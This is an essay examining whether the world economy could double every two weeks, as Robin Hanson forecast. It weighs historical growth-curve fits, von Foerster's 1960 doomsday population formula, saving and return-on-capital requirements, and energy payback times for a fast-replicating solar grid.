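The return on capital is how much new capital each unit produces in a year, after wear. Hanson estimated that in 1995 the world saved 34% of its output (counting investment in skills) at a return of 10% a year. Multiplying the two gives growth of 3.4% a year. Doubling every two weeks requires a continuously compounded growth rate of about 1,800% a year. If people save half of output, the return has to be about 3,600% a year, so every dollar of capital must produce $36 of new capital a year, or its own value every ten days.

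| Fraction saved | Return needed to double every year | Return needed to double every two weeks | Time for capital to earn back its cost at the two-week rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.5 | 90 | 4 days |
| 34% | 2.0 | 53 | 7 days |
| 50% | 1.4 | 36 | 10 days |
| 100% | 0.7 | 18 | 20 days |

A return of 36 is 360 times Hanson's estimate for 1995. It is also about 46 times Binder's central von Neumann growth rate, which is the return on capital when machines do all the work using 2017 methods.

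Hanson argues that a few spectacular investments would not raise growth much, because growth depends on the return from the worst project that anyone still funds. Few people own a long-term right to a promising project, so investors race to be first, and the race uses up the excess return. If a new product would earn a huge return in five years, someone will start on it in three, when it earns only slightly more than the going rate. To raise growth a lot, a technology has to make even the least attractive funded project enormously productive, so it has to improve nearly every kind of capital at once. Hanson lists energy, specialised labour, places to put waste, courts and regulatory approval among the things that could lag behind.

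Fast growth also requires people to be willing to save. People who expect to be far richer next year have little reason to put off spending, so they save only if the return is high. In Hanson's model, the return they require is about 3% (0.03) a year plus the growth rate of consumption per person. If consumption per person grows at 18 a year, savers require about 18 a year. Capital that yields 36 a year can pay them that even if half the benefit of each investment goes to other people.

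Hanson adds that the saving rate must be very close to the fraction of the benefit that investors keep. In his equations, the saving rate moves towards that fraction on its own as returns rise, so the match is less of a coincidence than it sounds. Similarly, in Trammell and Korinek's more general model, as long as returns keep rising, saving cannot fall fast enough to stop the acceleration unless people become steadily less willing to postpone consumption as they get richer. A return of 36 on the worst project is therefore harder to achieve than the required saving rate.

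Hanson concluded in 1998 that no single technology was likely to meet these conditions quickly, but that all technologies together might do so in about a century and a half. This is much more cautious than his extrapolations. Machines that can do every kind of work are the obvious candidate for a broad enough technology, and he later made that argument himself. But on Binder's figures, breadth alone raises the return only to about 1 a year, and the rest of the increase would have to come from faster machines.

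### Buyers, rules and rivals

A common objection is that nobody could buy so much if machines did all the work and wages fell away. Nordhaus replies that national income equals national output, so someone receives the money from whatever factories sell. In his model, nearly all of it goes to the owners of capital. That could be a political disaster, but the goods would still be sold. People haven't run out of wants, either. John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that his generation's grandchildren would struggle to fill their leisure, and Nordhaus sees no sign of it. In any case, while an economy doubles every few weeks, factory owners are the main buyers of what factories make.

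A better version of the objection is that most people save in order to consume later. If they want care, company and a house in a good location, a thousand times as many machines will not provide much more of these, and the machines will lose value relative to them. Nordhaus found signs of this in the United States, where spending on 89 kinds of goods and services since 1929 tended to shift away from those that became relatively cheap. Investors who care only about their own consumption might therefore stop investing well before the machine economy reaches any physical limit.

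Rules and habits could stop it sooner. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society but expect the pace to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the technology can do. They reject the view that superintelligence will simply remove such obstacles. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, repeats their example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that use lags decades behind invention in safety-critical fields. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after a famous 2005 race between driverless vehicles.

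These are examples of technology entering places full of people. An automated mine or smelter in an empty region has fewer patients, passengers and colleagues to satisfy, so decades may be the wrong comparison. But it still needs land, water, power lines and permission. An economy doubling every two weeks would double thirteen times, growing about 8,000-fold, during a six-month wait for a permit. A government could approve a vast zone in advance, but it would have to decide before anyone had seen what it was approving. Kapoor and colleagues think institutions can change, and they want serious reforms. Reforms that took years would be compatible with Binder's forecast but would do little to make Hanson's more plausible.

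The main argument against restraint is that rivals will not share it. Suppose two countries start with equal industries, and one lets its machine economy double every year while the other grows at 3% a year. After five years the first has 28 times as much industry as the second. If it doubled every two weeks instead, it would have about 90 times as much after three months. A government that feared its rival's army could hardly keep its own limits for long, and the same fear would keep investment going after consumers had lost interest in it. Nordhaus expected such rivalry, and warned that whoever develops superintelligence will soon have military, commercial and political adversaries close behind.

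Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. A speech about leading in AI is weak evidence that a government would waive its planning laws for smelters, and Sinha thinks such language distorts policy. Rivals might also agree on limits, or one might attack before the other pulled too far ahead. Still, a forecast that relies on every major power holding back for decades needs a reason why none of them would defect.

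Competition can loosen rules and raise saving, but it has much less effect on the return on capital. Even a country that saved all its output because it feared a rival would need capital that returned 18 times its value each year to double every two weeks.

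## Does the historical record support the extrapolation?

Only the figures for past growth support Hanson's forecast of two-week doublings, because the forecast doesn't depend on any particular machine. The figures cover two economic transitions, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. Hanson adds a third by including the growth of animal brains.

### Two jumps or three

The three speed-ups, of about 150, 246 and 144 times, look similar. If the logarithms of the speed-ups follow a bell curve, a standard formula can use even this small sample to estimate a range for the next one. With all three speed-ups, the next doubling time has a 90% chance of falling between five days and five weeks, but with only the two economic ones, that range widens to between 16 hours and more than seven months. Most of the apparent precision therefore comes from the speed-up that involves brains,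 which has the least to do with an economy. Both ranges also leave out any error in the past doubling times.

### The choice of curve

Only one of Hanson's two fits, the CES version, which has adjustable transitions, gives the forecast of a doubling every one to two weeks. The other fit is a sum of four growing terms. In the sum, growth speeds up four times, by factors of about 150, 270, 15 and 4, and the latest term doubles every 15 years. Hanson divides the 15 years by each factor to get a next doubling time of 0.1, 0.05, 1 or 4 years.

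The two small factors come from the awkward term with a 58-year doubling time. Someone who ignores that term and goes straight from farming to industry gets a speed-up of 57, and a next doubling time of 14 weeks. The starting point matters as much as the curve:

| Industrial doubling time | Basis | Speed-ups applied | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 years | CES fit | 144 to 246 | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
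| 15 years | Sum, all four jumps | 4 to 270 | 3 weeks to 4 years |
| 15 years | Sum, ignoring the 58-year term | 57 to 270 | 3 to 14 weeks |
| 22 years | Growth in 2026 | 60 to 250 | 5 to 19 weeks |
| 22 years | Growth in 2026, with the industrial speed-up recalculated | 41 to 246 | 5 to 28 weeks |

The last row corrects an inconsistency in the row above it. The speed-up of 60 assumes that industry doubles output every 15 years. If the right figure is 22 years, industry grows only 41 times as fast as farming did. Only the first row includes two weeks, and it starts from a doubling time that the world economy has never reached.

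Hanson prefers the CES fit, whose squared error is 8.5% smaller. That difference would favour it by about 11 to 1 if the errors at his 54 data points were independent, but most of the error comes from swings lasting 500 to 1,500 years, so neighbouring points have largely the same errors. With perhaps a dozen independent errors since 10,000 BC, the odds are less than 2 to 1. Roodman criticises this general method of curve-fitting because it adds an error term at the end, whereas a real shock such as a plague would also change all later growth.

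The plain sum also did better in Hanson's own test on data up to 1900. It forecast 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, while the CES version forecast 22-fold. Actual growth was 37-fold.

### Growth since 2000

Hanson's data stop in 2000, so the years since then are a second test. On the CES curve, world output should have quadrupled between 2000 and 2026 and should now be growing by almost 6% a year.

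World output has grown much less than the extrapolation implies. It was $74 trillion in 2019, twice its 2000 level, according to Roodman's account of his research at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Even if output had grown by 3.5% every year since 2019, with no pandemic, it would now be only about two and a half times its 2000 level. Forecasters expect growth of just over 3% for 2026.

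Measurement explains part of the gap. Hanson's series includes De Long's allowance for new kinds of goods. If that allowance continued at its average pace of 0.7% a year, output has roughly tripled since 2000. This is fairly close to the 3.3-fold growth that the plain sum implies, but still well short of the CES fit.

Twenty-six years of slow growth cannot refute a curve that allows for swings lasting centuries. But the CES fit has now done worse than the plain sum in both tests, and the case for starting from 6.3 years instead of 15 or 22 depends on the CES fit.

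### One accelerating curve

Some economists see continuous acceleration in the record rather than separate eras. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) explains how this could have happened. Better technology lets the land feed more people, and population rises until most people are back at subsistence. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Doubling the population therefore doubles the growth rates of both technology and population.

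In Kremer's table, population rises about 24,000-fold between one million BC and 1960, and its growth rate rises about 6,800-fold. *Historical economic growth trends*, by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, finds a similar pattern in De Long's output series, where the growth rate rises roughly in line with the size of the economy.

Roodman uses a more general equation:

growth rate = s × y^B

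Here y is world output, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth responds to size. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, growth is proportional to size, as in Kremer's simplest model. With any B above 0, the growth is hyperbolic and output reaches infinity on a definite date. Solving the equation gives a simple rule for the doubling time:

doubling time = 0.693 × B × time left until that date

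Roodman estimates B at 0.55 from world product since 10,000 BC. A curve with that value passes through every doubling time on its way to infinity:

| Doubling time | Time left until infinite output | Growth in output since the doubling time was 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.6 years | 1 |
| 1 month | 11 weeks | about 90-fold |
| 2 weeks | 37 days | about 380-fold |
| 1 week | 18 days | about 1,300-fold |
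| 1 day | 2.6 days | about 46,000-fold |

On this reading, the economy's doubling time is two weeks only momentarily. Eighteen days later it is one week, and output has grown by a factor of only three and a half. The curve gives no reason to expect the doubling time to settle at two weeks rather than at two months or two days.

Growth can't follow the curve all the way to infinity, and it could easily fall short before the doubling time reaches two weeks. In his account for Open Philanthropy, Roodman points out that innovations take time to spread, while his equations treat them as spreading instantly. A year's delay in putting a new idea to use matters little when output doubles every twenty years, but a great deal when it doubles every month. In one of his simulations, the economy uses up its natural resources as it takes off, and output then collapses.

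Hanson's predicted growth mode might not last long. Foraging and farming each lasted between seven and nine doublings. If a mode with two-week doublings did the same, it would end in about four months, and another speed-up like the earlier ones would then have the economy doubling every hour or two. Roodman similarly argues that repeatedly applying Hanson's method leads to a singularity of its own. Hanson avoids this conclusion only because he expects physical limits to end the series of speed-ups.

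### How well the single curve fits

Roodman's main technical advance was to build randomness into the growth process itself, so that a bad century delays all later growth. He then ran the fitted model forward many times from 10,000 BC. In one run the economy takes off by 3000 BC, and in others it hasn't taken off by AD 5000. Actual world product mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. When the simulations start from 2019 output instead, the median date for infinite output is 2047, give or take 16 years.

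He also checked whether the model could have predicted each data point from the earlier ones. If the model were right, the data points should be spread evenly across the percentiles of its predictions. But output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th, and the four figures since 1990 are all low. Growth was therefore faster in the nineteenth century than a single accelerating curve would produce, and it has been slower in recent decades.

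Actual growth is falling further below Roodman's hyperbolic curve. The simplest version of the curve, in which output becomes infinite in 2047, implies growth of about 6.5% in 2019 and nearly 9% in 2026. Such a curve has growth of 3.2%, the actual rate, 58 years before output becomes infinite, which would move that date from 2047 to the 2080s. The curve has therefore overestimated growth by more than Hanson's CES fit did.

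Its main advantage is that it comes with a theory. If an economy doubles its workers, machines and skills over a generation, and also doubles its technology, output rises fourfold. If it keeps investing the same share of output, each input, including technology, triples over the next generation, and output rises another ninefold. Roodman shows that standard growth models usually behave like this once technology depends on investment, and that they give steady growth only if the modeller assumes that some input grows steadily. Hanson's sum of exponentials has no comparable theory. Taken literally, it implies that the industrial economy was already growing at its present rate two million years ago, but was too small to notice.

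### How good the ancient figures are

All these curves depend on much the same population estimates. De Long still describes the long-run figures as "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses" in *The Practice & Scope of Economic History* (2026), his notes for a graduate course.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020), Ben Garfinkel reports that, as far as he can tell, Kremer's figures from 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. De Long and Hanson used the same figures for that period, so Hanson's 909-year doubling time for farming partly depends on that paragraph too.

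Garfinkel also looked at the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period, which archaeologists use as a rough index of population. These counts often show isolated bursts of growth and fit a steady acceleration poorly. When he estimated B from population figures up to 1700, the plausible range was about -0.2 to 0.5, which includes 0. He concludes that the pre-industrial data give very little support to hyperbolic growth, and that nobody really knows how growth rates changed in that period.

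Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who favours continuous acceleration, replied. He accepted that a 50% error in the population figure for AD 1 could by itself explain why growth looks faster from AD 1 to 1500 than from 10,000 BC to AD 1. But he thought this mostly removed one piece of evidence and left the larger pattern intact. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000. Kremer's table has an increase of only about 42-fold, so growth must have sped up at some point. Christiano conceded that this argument is also sensitive to the figure for AD 1. If population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same rate implies an earlier increase of about 100-fold, which is much easier to believe.

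He also argued that a model with separate eras should face a higher standard of proof because it has more adjustable parameters. Hanson's fits each have eight, while a basic hyperbolic curve has three. Hanson found that a sum of only three exponentials fitted visibly worse, because growth after 1500 accelerated too gradually for it to match.

In the same discussion, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B is 1. Any value above 0 eventually leads to infinite output, so rejecting Kremer's value of 1 doesn't reject accelerating growth. Garfinkel accepted this and agreed that he had never said clearly what result would have confirmed the hypothesis. But his estimate from the data up to 1700 still doesn't rule out a B of 0. The evidence for a positive value comes largely from the industrial era, and a single jump would explain that era equally well.

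The weakness of the ancient figures also affects estimates of how sudden the next transition might be. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* looks for times when output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. The only such accelerations it finds were between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. In Kremer's table, population rises from 7 to 14 million between 4000 and 3000 BC, and both numbers belong to the period whose figures Garfinkel traced to one paragraph.

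The industrial revolution, for which the data are far better, was not sharp in this sense. If the next transition were equally gradual, the economy would double at least four times as its doubling time fell from 22 years to two weeks. Those doublings might take ten years, two and a half years, 32 weeks and eight weeks, which would give people years of unmistakable warning.

### A single event, now slowing down

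On a third reading of the record, industrialisation happened once and need not lead to still faster growth. Some obstacle held growth back, on this reading, and growth moved to a higher level once people overcame it, which took them a few centuries at most. Garfinkel leans towards a view of this kind, though without much confidence.

One reason is that the industrial revolution was local. Britain produced a very large share of the key inventions, while China, with about 30 times as many people, made little technical progress in the same period. A theory in which more people produce more ideas does not easily explain this. Kremer's partial answer is that ideas cross borders, so his model applies to the total population of all places in contact with one another, and that poverty or bad institutions can keep a populous country from inventing much. But this leaves most of what was special about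 Britain unexplained.

The obstacle may instead have been a lack of energy. Before coal, nearly all useful energy came from plants, which people ate, burned or fed to animals, and this limited how much each person could produce. Christiano objected that growth was already accelerating before coal mattered much. Garfinkel agreed about the timing and attributed the growth between 1500 and 1800 mostly to new crops from the Americas and expanding trade. In his account, this growth brought Britain to the point where coal and organised invention could drive further growth.

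If industrialisation was a single event, its effects may be wearing off. Anton Howes, a historian of the industrial revolution, pointed out in the same discussion that the gains from any one improvement eventually run out. The first farms to adopt tractors gain a lot, later ones gain less, and eventually every farm has one. Long-run growth looks smooth only because new improvements keep arriving. One reader suggested that the supply of major inventions is finite and people found most of them in the past 200 years.

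Some modern data also weigh against the extrapolation. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, because people have fewer children as they become richer. That breaks the link in Kremer's model between better technology and more inventors. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) finds that productivity has risen by roughly constant amounts, not constant percentages, across many countries and periods. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it takes 50 years to double and another 100 to double again. Output can grow faster than productivity if people also add machines and workers. Philippon also finds that the size of the yearly gain has changed at some points in the more distant past, so this account also includes jumps.

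The slowdown may not be permanent. Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. Falling birth rates stopped economies from turning extra output into extra inventors, but machines that could do research might restore that link. Cold Takes makes a similar argument and adds that it follows from standard growth theory even if past growth doesn't fit a hyperbolic curve, though a good fit would strengthen it.

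Past transitions are weak evidence of how likely another one is. Suppose each doubling of output has the same chance of ending the current growth mode. Two modes have ended in about 27 doublings since the start of foraging, or about one every 13 doublings. At present growth rates, that implies about a 30% chance that a new mode begins within a century. Garfinkel thinks this kind of reasoning would put the chance of at least one more transition at some point above 50%. These estimates are unreliable because they rest on only two past cases, but they are too high to ignore.

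### What survives the bad data

Growth has certainly become much faster, and two calculations show this without relying on an ancient census. If world output had always doubled every 22 years, as it does today, counting back from $74 trillion would give only $400 by about the year 1200, roughly what one person needs to survive for a year. Growth must therefore have been far slower for most of the time before industry. A similar calculation shows that growth was slower during foraging than during farming. If the population had always doubled every 909 years, as it did in the farming era, counting back from four million people in 10,000 BC would give a single person in about 30,000 BC, when people had already lived for hundreds of thousands of years. If the four million is wrong by a factor of ten, that date moves by only 3,000 years.

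The size of the jumps is less certain. By Kremer's figures, population grew about 0.06% a year between AD 1 and 1500. If the true population in AD 1 was only half his estimate, the rate was about 0.11%, and the world economy today grows about 30 times as fast. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to about nine months, which happens to be close to what Binder calculates for fully automated industry. Going from a doubling time of 22 years to one of two weeks would be a 570-fold jump, more than twice the largest in either of Hanson's fits.

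## Is the figure absurd or only unfamiliar?

Most people who hear that the world economy might double every two weeks think the idea is absurd. Hanson expected this. Near the end of his May 2000 paper, he grants that the forecast may sound "too fantastic to take seriously", but he answers that forecasts of the earlier transitions "would have seemed similarly fantastic" to people living before them. Saint-Andre (2004), in *Phase Shifts*, spells out the two cases. As premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

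1. A forager, used to output that doubled every 225,000 years, would have thought a doubling every 900 years preposterous, and would have been wrong.
2. A farmer, used to a doubling every 900 years, would have thought a doubling every 15 years preposterous, and would also have been wrong.
3. People today find two-week doublings preposterous for the same reason, which is that they have never known anything like them.
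4. So their reaction is little evidence against the forecast.

The premise about the forager is doubtful, because no forager could have noticed either growth rate. Even at the farming rate, output grows by only about 5.5% over a seventy-year life. The farmer is the argument's only good precedent. An economy that doubles every 15 years grows 25-fold in seventy years, and nothing in a farmer's experience resembled that.

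Davidson uses the same reasoning in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy on whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year before 2100. One objection is that 30% is far outside the observed range. Davidson replies that growth rates of 0.3% in 1400 and 3% in 1900 were also above anything seen before, so anyone who relied on the observed range would have been wrong both times.

Davidson also describes a survey in which every expert thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year, on average, up to 2100. But the survey had given them growth rates only for 1900 to 2000, and he thinks some might have given fast growth a higher probability if they had seen the longer record.

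People scoff at nearly every forecast far outside their experience, whether or not it later comes true, so their scoffing is weak evidence that a forecast is false.

But the argument from unfamiliarity only removes an objection to the forecast and supplies no evidence for it. It would work just as well for a doubling time of one second, two months or two years, so it gives no reason to prefer one figure to another. A commenter at Econlib (2010) similarly complained that Hanson's model seemed to set no lower limit on the doubling time. Hanson, however, gets the two-week figure from past speed-ups and uses the argument from unfamiliarity only to defend it.

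The two precedents are also a biased sample, because something extraordinary happened in both. A fair sample would include the absurd-sounding forecasts that failed, and there are far more of those. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) lists about 280 dated predictions of the end of the world, the earliest for AD 66 to 70. Every one whose date has passed was wrong. Most came from religious prophecy, so they are a poor comparison for a growth curve, but one was a curve fitted to two thousand years of data.

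### Infinite population on Friday the thirteenth

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The three worked in an electrical engineering department, and they published their result in the journal Science. They found that this formula matched the estimates with a typical error of about 7%:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

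As the year approaches 2026.87, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the population approaches infinity, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. The population always doubles in about half the time remaining before that date, so a doubling takes 33 years in 1960, about five years in 2016 and six months at the end of 2025. Von Foerster chose 13 November 2026 as the final date because it was his birthday, and the margin of error was five and a half years either way.

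The formula also seemed to pass a test on older data. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that, using the population figures of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30. But they noticed that the curve gave absurd results when extended far enough back, since it put the first human being about 200 billion years ago.

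The date passed three weeks ago. The formula implied more than 25 billion people by 2020, according to a Science article reposted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). It implied about 54 billion by the middle of 2023, when the actual number was 8.06 billion.

It is harder to say when the fit broke, because the growth rate diverged from the formula long before the population did. In 1968 the formula implied growth of 1.7% a year, while actual growth peaked at 2.1%, so the population exceeded the forecast for a while. The formula's growth rate reached 2.1% in about 1980, after actual growth had been falling for a decade. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) accordingly dates the visible divergence to the late 1970s.

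But the population was already ahead of the forecast, and that lead took years to disappear. Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found it still ahead in 1994, although by 2010 the data no longer supported the model. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the curve to the years from 1700 to 2000 and still got a good match, with the curve reaching infinity in 2030. His data clearly depart from the curve only after 2000, and he now expects population to peak around 2030 instead. Someone who judged the forecast only by how well the curve fitted would have learned of the change about thirty years late.

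The change came because people chose to have fewer children. Von Foerster hadn't allowed for this, as the population biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. According to the 1960 paper, the way to hold population steady was to cut the birth rate by about that much, but population is still growing because people also live longer.

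Curves fitted to output have failed in the same way. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) shows that a hyperbolic curve closely matches world GDP from AD 1 to 1973, but the best-fitting curve reaches infinite GDP in 2006. Hanson's own hyperbolic fit reaches it two years earlier.

Von Foerster may never have believed the forecast. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing it with him and says he wanted people to act on population growth and to see that past data are a poor guide to systems that can regulate themselves. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, finds his intentions harder to read, since he had trained as a magician and defended the article in apparent seriousness in letters to *Science*. If Rocha is right, the paper is a poor example of a sincere forecast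 that failed, but it still shows how closely a curve can match the past while giving a wildly wrong future.

The forecast's critics did not do very well either. In 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that events would prove it unreliable in record time, but it stayed fairly accurate for about three decades. Demographers correctly objected that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy, since even a nine-month doubling would require every woman and girl on Earth to have twins. But the curve did not reach doublings that fast until 2025, long after it had failed for another reason.

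### Three meanings of "absurd"

A forecast can seem absurd because it lies outside past experience, because it conflicts with known physics, or because nobody knows how it could happen. The argument that the figure is merely unfamiliar addresses only the first objection.

| Meaning of "absurd" | Doubling every two weeks | Doubling every second |
|---|---|---|
| Outside past experience | Yes, about 390 times as fast as the fastest growth on record | Yes |
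| In conflict with known physics | No, if it lasts only a short time | Yes |
| Without any known way of happening | Partly: there are designs and living examples for some pieces, but none for a whole economy | Yes |

If output means physical goods, growth at one doubling a second would conflict with physics almost at once. Everything people have built weighs roughly a trillion tonnes, and after 33 doublings it would weigh more than the Earth. The extra material would have to come from beyond Earth, but in 33 seconds even light travels only 10 million kilometres, about a quarter of the distance to the nearest other planet at its closest. At one doubling every two weeks, the same growth would take about 15 months. So physics limits how long two-week doublings could last, but this calculation doesn't rule out a few months of them.

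Duckweed and algae can double faster than every two weeks, so physics allows growth that fast, but nobody has shown how a whole economy could do it. The serious objection to Hanson's figure is therefore that there is no known way to reach it, and the examples of the forager and the farmer don't help answer that objection.

Not knowing how the economy could double every week or two doesn't prove that it can't. In 1700 nobody could have explained how output would come to double every 15 years, and it happened anyway. But a farmer who had guessed 15 years would have had no good reason to prefer that figure to 150 years or 15 weeks.

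### What a mechanism adds to a curve

Bayes' rule lets us compare the two kinds of evidence. It multiplies the odds on a forecast by the chance of seeing the evidence if the forecast is right, divided by the chance of seeing it if the forecast is wrong. Suppose someone starts with a 1% probability, or odds of 1 to 99, that the economy will double in two weeks at some point this century. The percentages below are invented, and each row starts from 1%.

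| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the forecast is right | Chance if it is wrong | Odds multiply by | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another curve fits past output and points to weeks | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| Engineers publish a plausible design with untested steps | 60% | 20% | 3 | 2.9% |
| Within twenty years, engineers build a small system that copies itself in two weeks, including its mines and power supply | 30% | 1% | 30 | 23% |
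| Twenty years pass and nobody has built one | 70% | 99% | 0.7 | 0.7% |

The curve changes the estimate little because past output is the same whether or not the economy later speeds up, and several curves usually fit it. A second curve fitted to the same data would add even less. The working system changes the estimate a lot because it would be very hard to build if two-week doublings were impossible. The 1% allows for a system that works but that shortages or laws keep from spreading. Drexler's molecular replicators belong with the untested designs.

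The bottom row covers the farmer's situation. Failing to find a mechanism lowers the probability only from 1% to 0.7%, because many real changes happen before anyone has worked out how they could. People can reasonably disagree about every percentage in the table. But a curve would be as informative as a working system only if curves that predict doubling within weeks almost never fit the past when the forecast is false. The record of hyperbolic fits makes that hard to believe.

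A mechanism for faster growth also has to account for the steps that limit its speed. Von Foerster and colleagues proposed that people who can communicate form coalitions against nature, so a larger population copes better and grows faster. That is a reasonable account of why growth might speed up, but it leaves out pregnancies and parents' decisions, which set the pace of births. Explaining two-week doublings by machine workers has the same weakness, because it leaves out the time it takes to build mines and power stations.

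Davidson likewise decides whether to trust an extrapolation by asking whether the mechanism behind it still operates. Models that extrapolate the long acceleration of world output depend on extra output leading to more people, but this stopped happening in rich countries around 1880. He therefore concludes that we should not trust their predictions of explosive growth unless AI becomes able to replace human workers.

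Until someone settles that question, Davidson recommends what he calls the "ignorance story". Based only on the steady growth of rich countries over the past 150 years and the acceleration of world output over the past 10,000, he would neither rule out nor confidently expect annual growth above 30% by 2100. He gives more weight to the steady trend for the near future and more to the acceleration over longer periods. In his full report, he concludes that both explosive growth and stagnation are plausible.

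This kind of ignorance is a reason to keep a wide range of possibilities open, but it gives little support to a narrow forecast such as 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. At Davidson's threshold of 30% growth a year, the economy doubles every 2.6 years. Doubling every two weeks is nearly 70 times as fast, so someone could accept everything Davidson writes about unprecedented growth and still think Hanson's figure very unlikely.

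In June 1998, three months before the first draft of his extrapolation, Hanson himself asked for more than a trend. He wrote that anyone who expects a new technology to cause explosive growth should explain "in standard economic terminology" why it would raise the return on nearly every kind of capital. Free electricity generation would fail this test, at least at first, because by his account consumers pay mostly for delivery. He also criticised people who assumed that the economy must soon double as fast as computers improve, since other physical processes take time too.

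Hanson's 2000 paper does not meet this standard. On how the economy could grow so fast, he finds it "suggestive" that computer hardware had been doubling every one to two years, which is close to the reasoning he had criticised. Even that pace is 26 to 52 times slower than doubling every two weeks. Binder's forecast of a doubling time of about a year comes much closer to meeting the standard, because readers can check how much capital each industry needs and how much it produces. A case for two weeks would need the same accounting, with the time it takes to copy every part of the economy that the rest depends on.

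## Could the energy supply copy itself in weeks, and for how long?

In June 2026 Binder did this accounting for energy, calculating how soon a power system could deliver enough energy to build a second one like it, using designs that go beyond anything now in mass production. It would take about ten days for the grid alone, and about two weeks per doubling if the factories that make the grid have to multiply too. A shortage of energy therefore need not prevent the economy from doubling every two weeks, though neither the economy nor the grid would necessarily grow that fast.

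### Energy payback time

The energy payback time of a power system is the time it takes to deliver as much energy as its construction used. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and delivers 10 MJ a day, its payback time is ten days. Suppose all of that energy goes into making more panels. Each panel then adds a tenth of a panel a day, so the stock grows at a rate of 0.1 a day and doubles every 6.9 days. (This is less than ten days because new panels start helping before the old ones have paid for themselves.) The general rule is:

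shortest possible doubling time = 0.693 × energy payback time

An economy that runs on these panels can't keep growing faster than that, even if nothing else limits it. It could grow faster by burning fuel or wasting less energy, but not for many doublings.

Today's power systems take around a year to produce as much energy as was used to build them, according to published estimates. Some estimates look shorter because analysts often count a system's output as the fuel that a power station would have burned to make the same electricity, instead of the electricity itself.

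Binder also calculated payback times from the American input-output tables, for an economy with robots in place of workers and without the offices and payrolls that serve people. If that economy ran entirely on today's kind of solar farm, electricity would have a payback time of 1.6 years and could not double in less than 13 months. But making energy cheaper has only a limited effect on the economy as a whole:

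| Energy supply of the automated economy | Von Neumann growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's solar farms | 0.48 | 17 months |
| Today's mix of fuels | 1.15 | 7 months |
| Free and unlimited energy | 1.5 | 5 to 6 months |

If energy were free, steel mills and machine tools would limit how fast industry could grow. So a power system that copied itself in two weeks would not, on its own, bring industry like that of 2017 anywhere near a two-week doubling time.

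### Thinner, not more efficient

Making a material from what the Earth's crust and air provide takes a minimum amount of energy, whatever the process. Iron ore is iron bound to oxygen, and separating them takes at least 6.6 MJ per kilogram of steel. Steelmakers now use about 13 MJ. Aluminium takes at least 29 MJ per kilogram and producers now use 76, though part of that gap comes from counting the fuel used to generate the electricity. Binder compared 123 materials in this way and found that the bulk ones are already fairly close to their minimum. The best iron and aluminium plants are within a factor of about two of the minimum, and decades of engineering have barely changed that.

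A power system that copies itself much faster therefore has to use much less material. Binder chose solar power for the design because fossil fuels run out and warm the climate, nuclear plants take a long time to build, and wind and hydropower can't grow enough.

The solar panel in this design is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which machines would unroll across the ground like farm sheeting and pin down with steel staples. It weighs 100 grams per square metre, about a hundredth as much as an ordinary glass panel. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light so strongly that half a micrometre is enough. In a sunny place, where sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre over day and night, each square metre of film would deliver about 40 watts. Making that square metre takes 4.1 MJ, which the film would generate in about 28 hours.

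Most of the weight of a present-day solar panel helps it survive 25 years outdoors. Binder designs everything to last one year, because a stock that doubles every few weeks is nearly all new.

Moving and storing the power adds more to the payback time than collecting it does. The table gives the payback time of each part for a grid that sends its power 1,000 kilometres.

| Part | Payback time with today's processes | At the thermodynamic minimum |
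|---|---|---|
| Film panels | 1.8 days | 0.5 days |
| Cables, converters and the long-distance line | 6.6 days | 2.3 days |
| Batteries | 2.0 days | 0.6 days |
| Whole system | 10.4 days | 3.4 days |

The line consists of bare aluminium conductors on steel towers. The whole system takes 4.3 days to supply as much energy as was used to build it if its users are next to the panels, but 28 days if the line must carry the power 3,000 kilometres.

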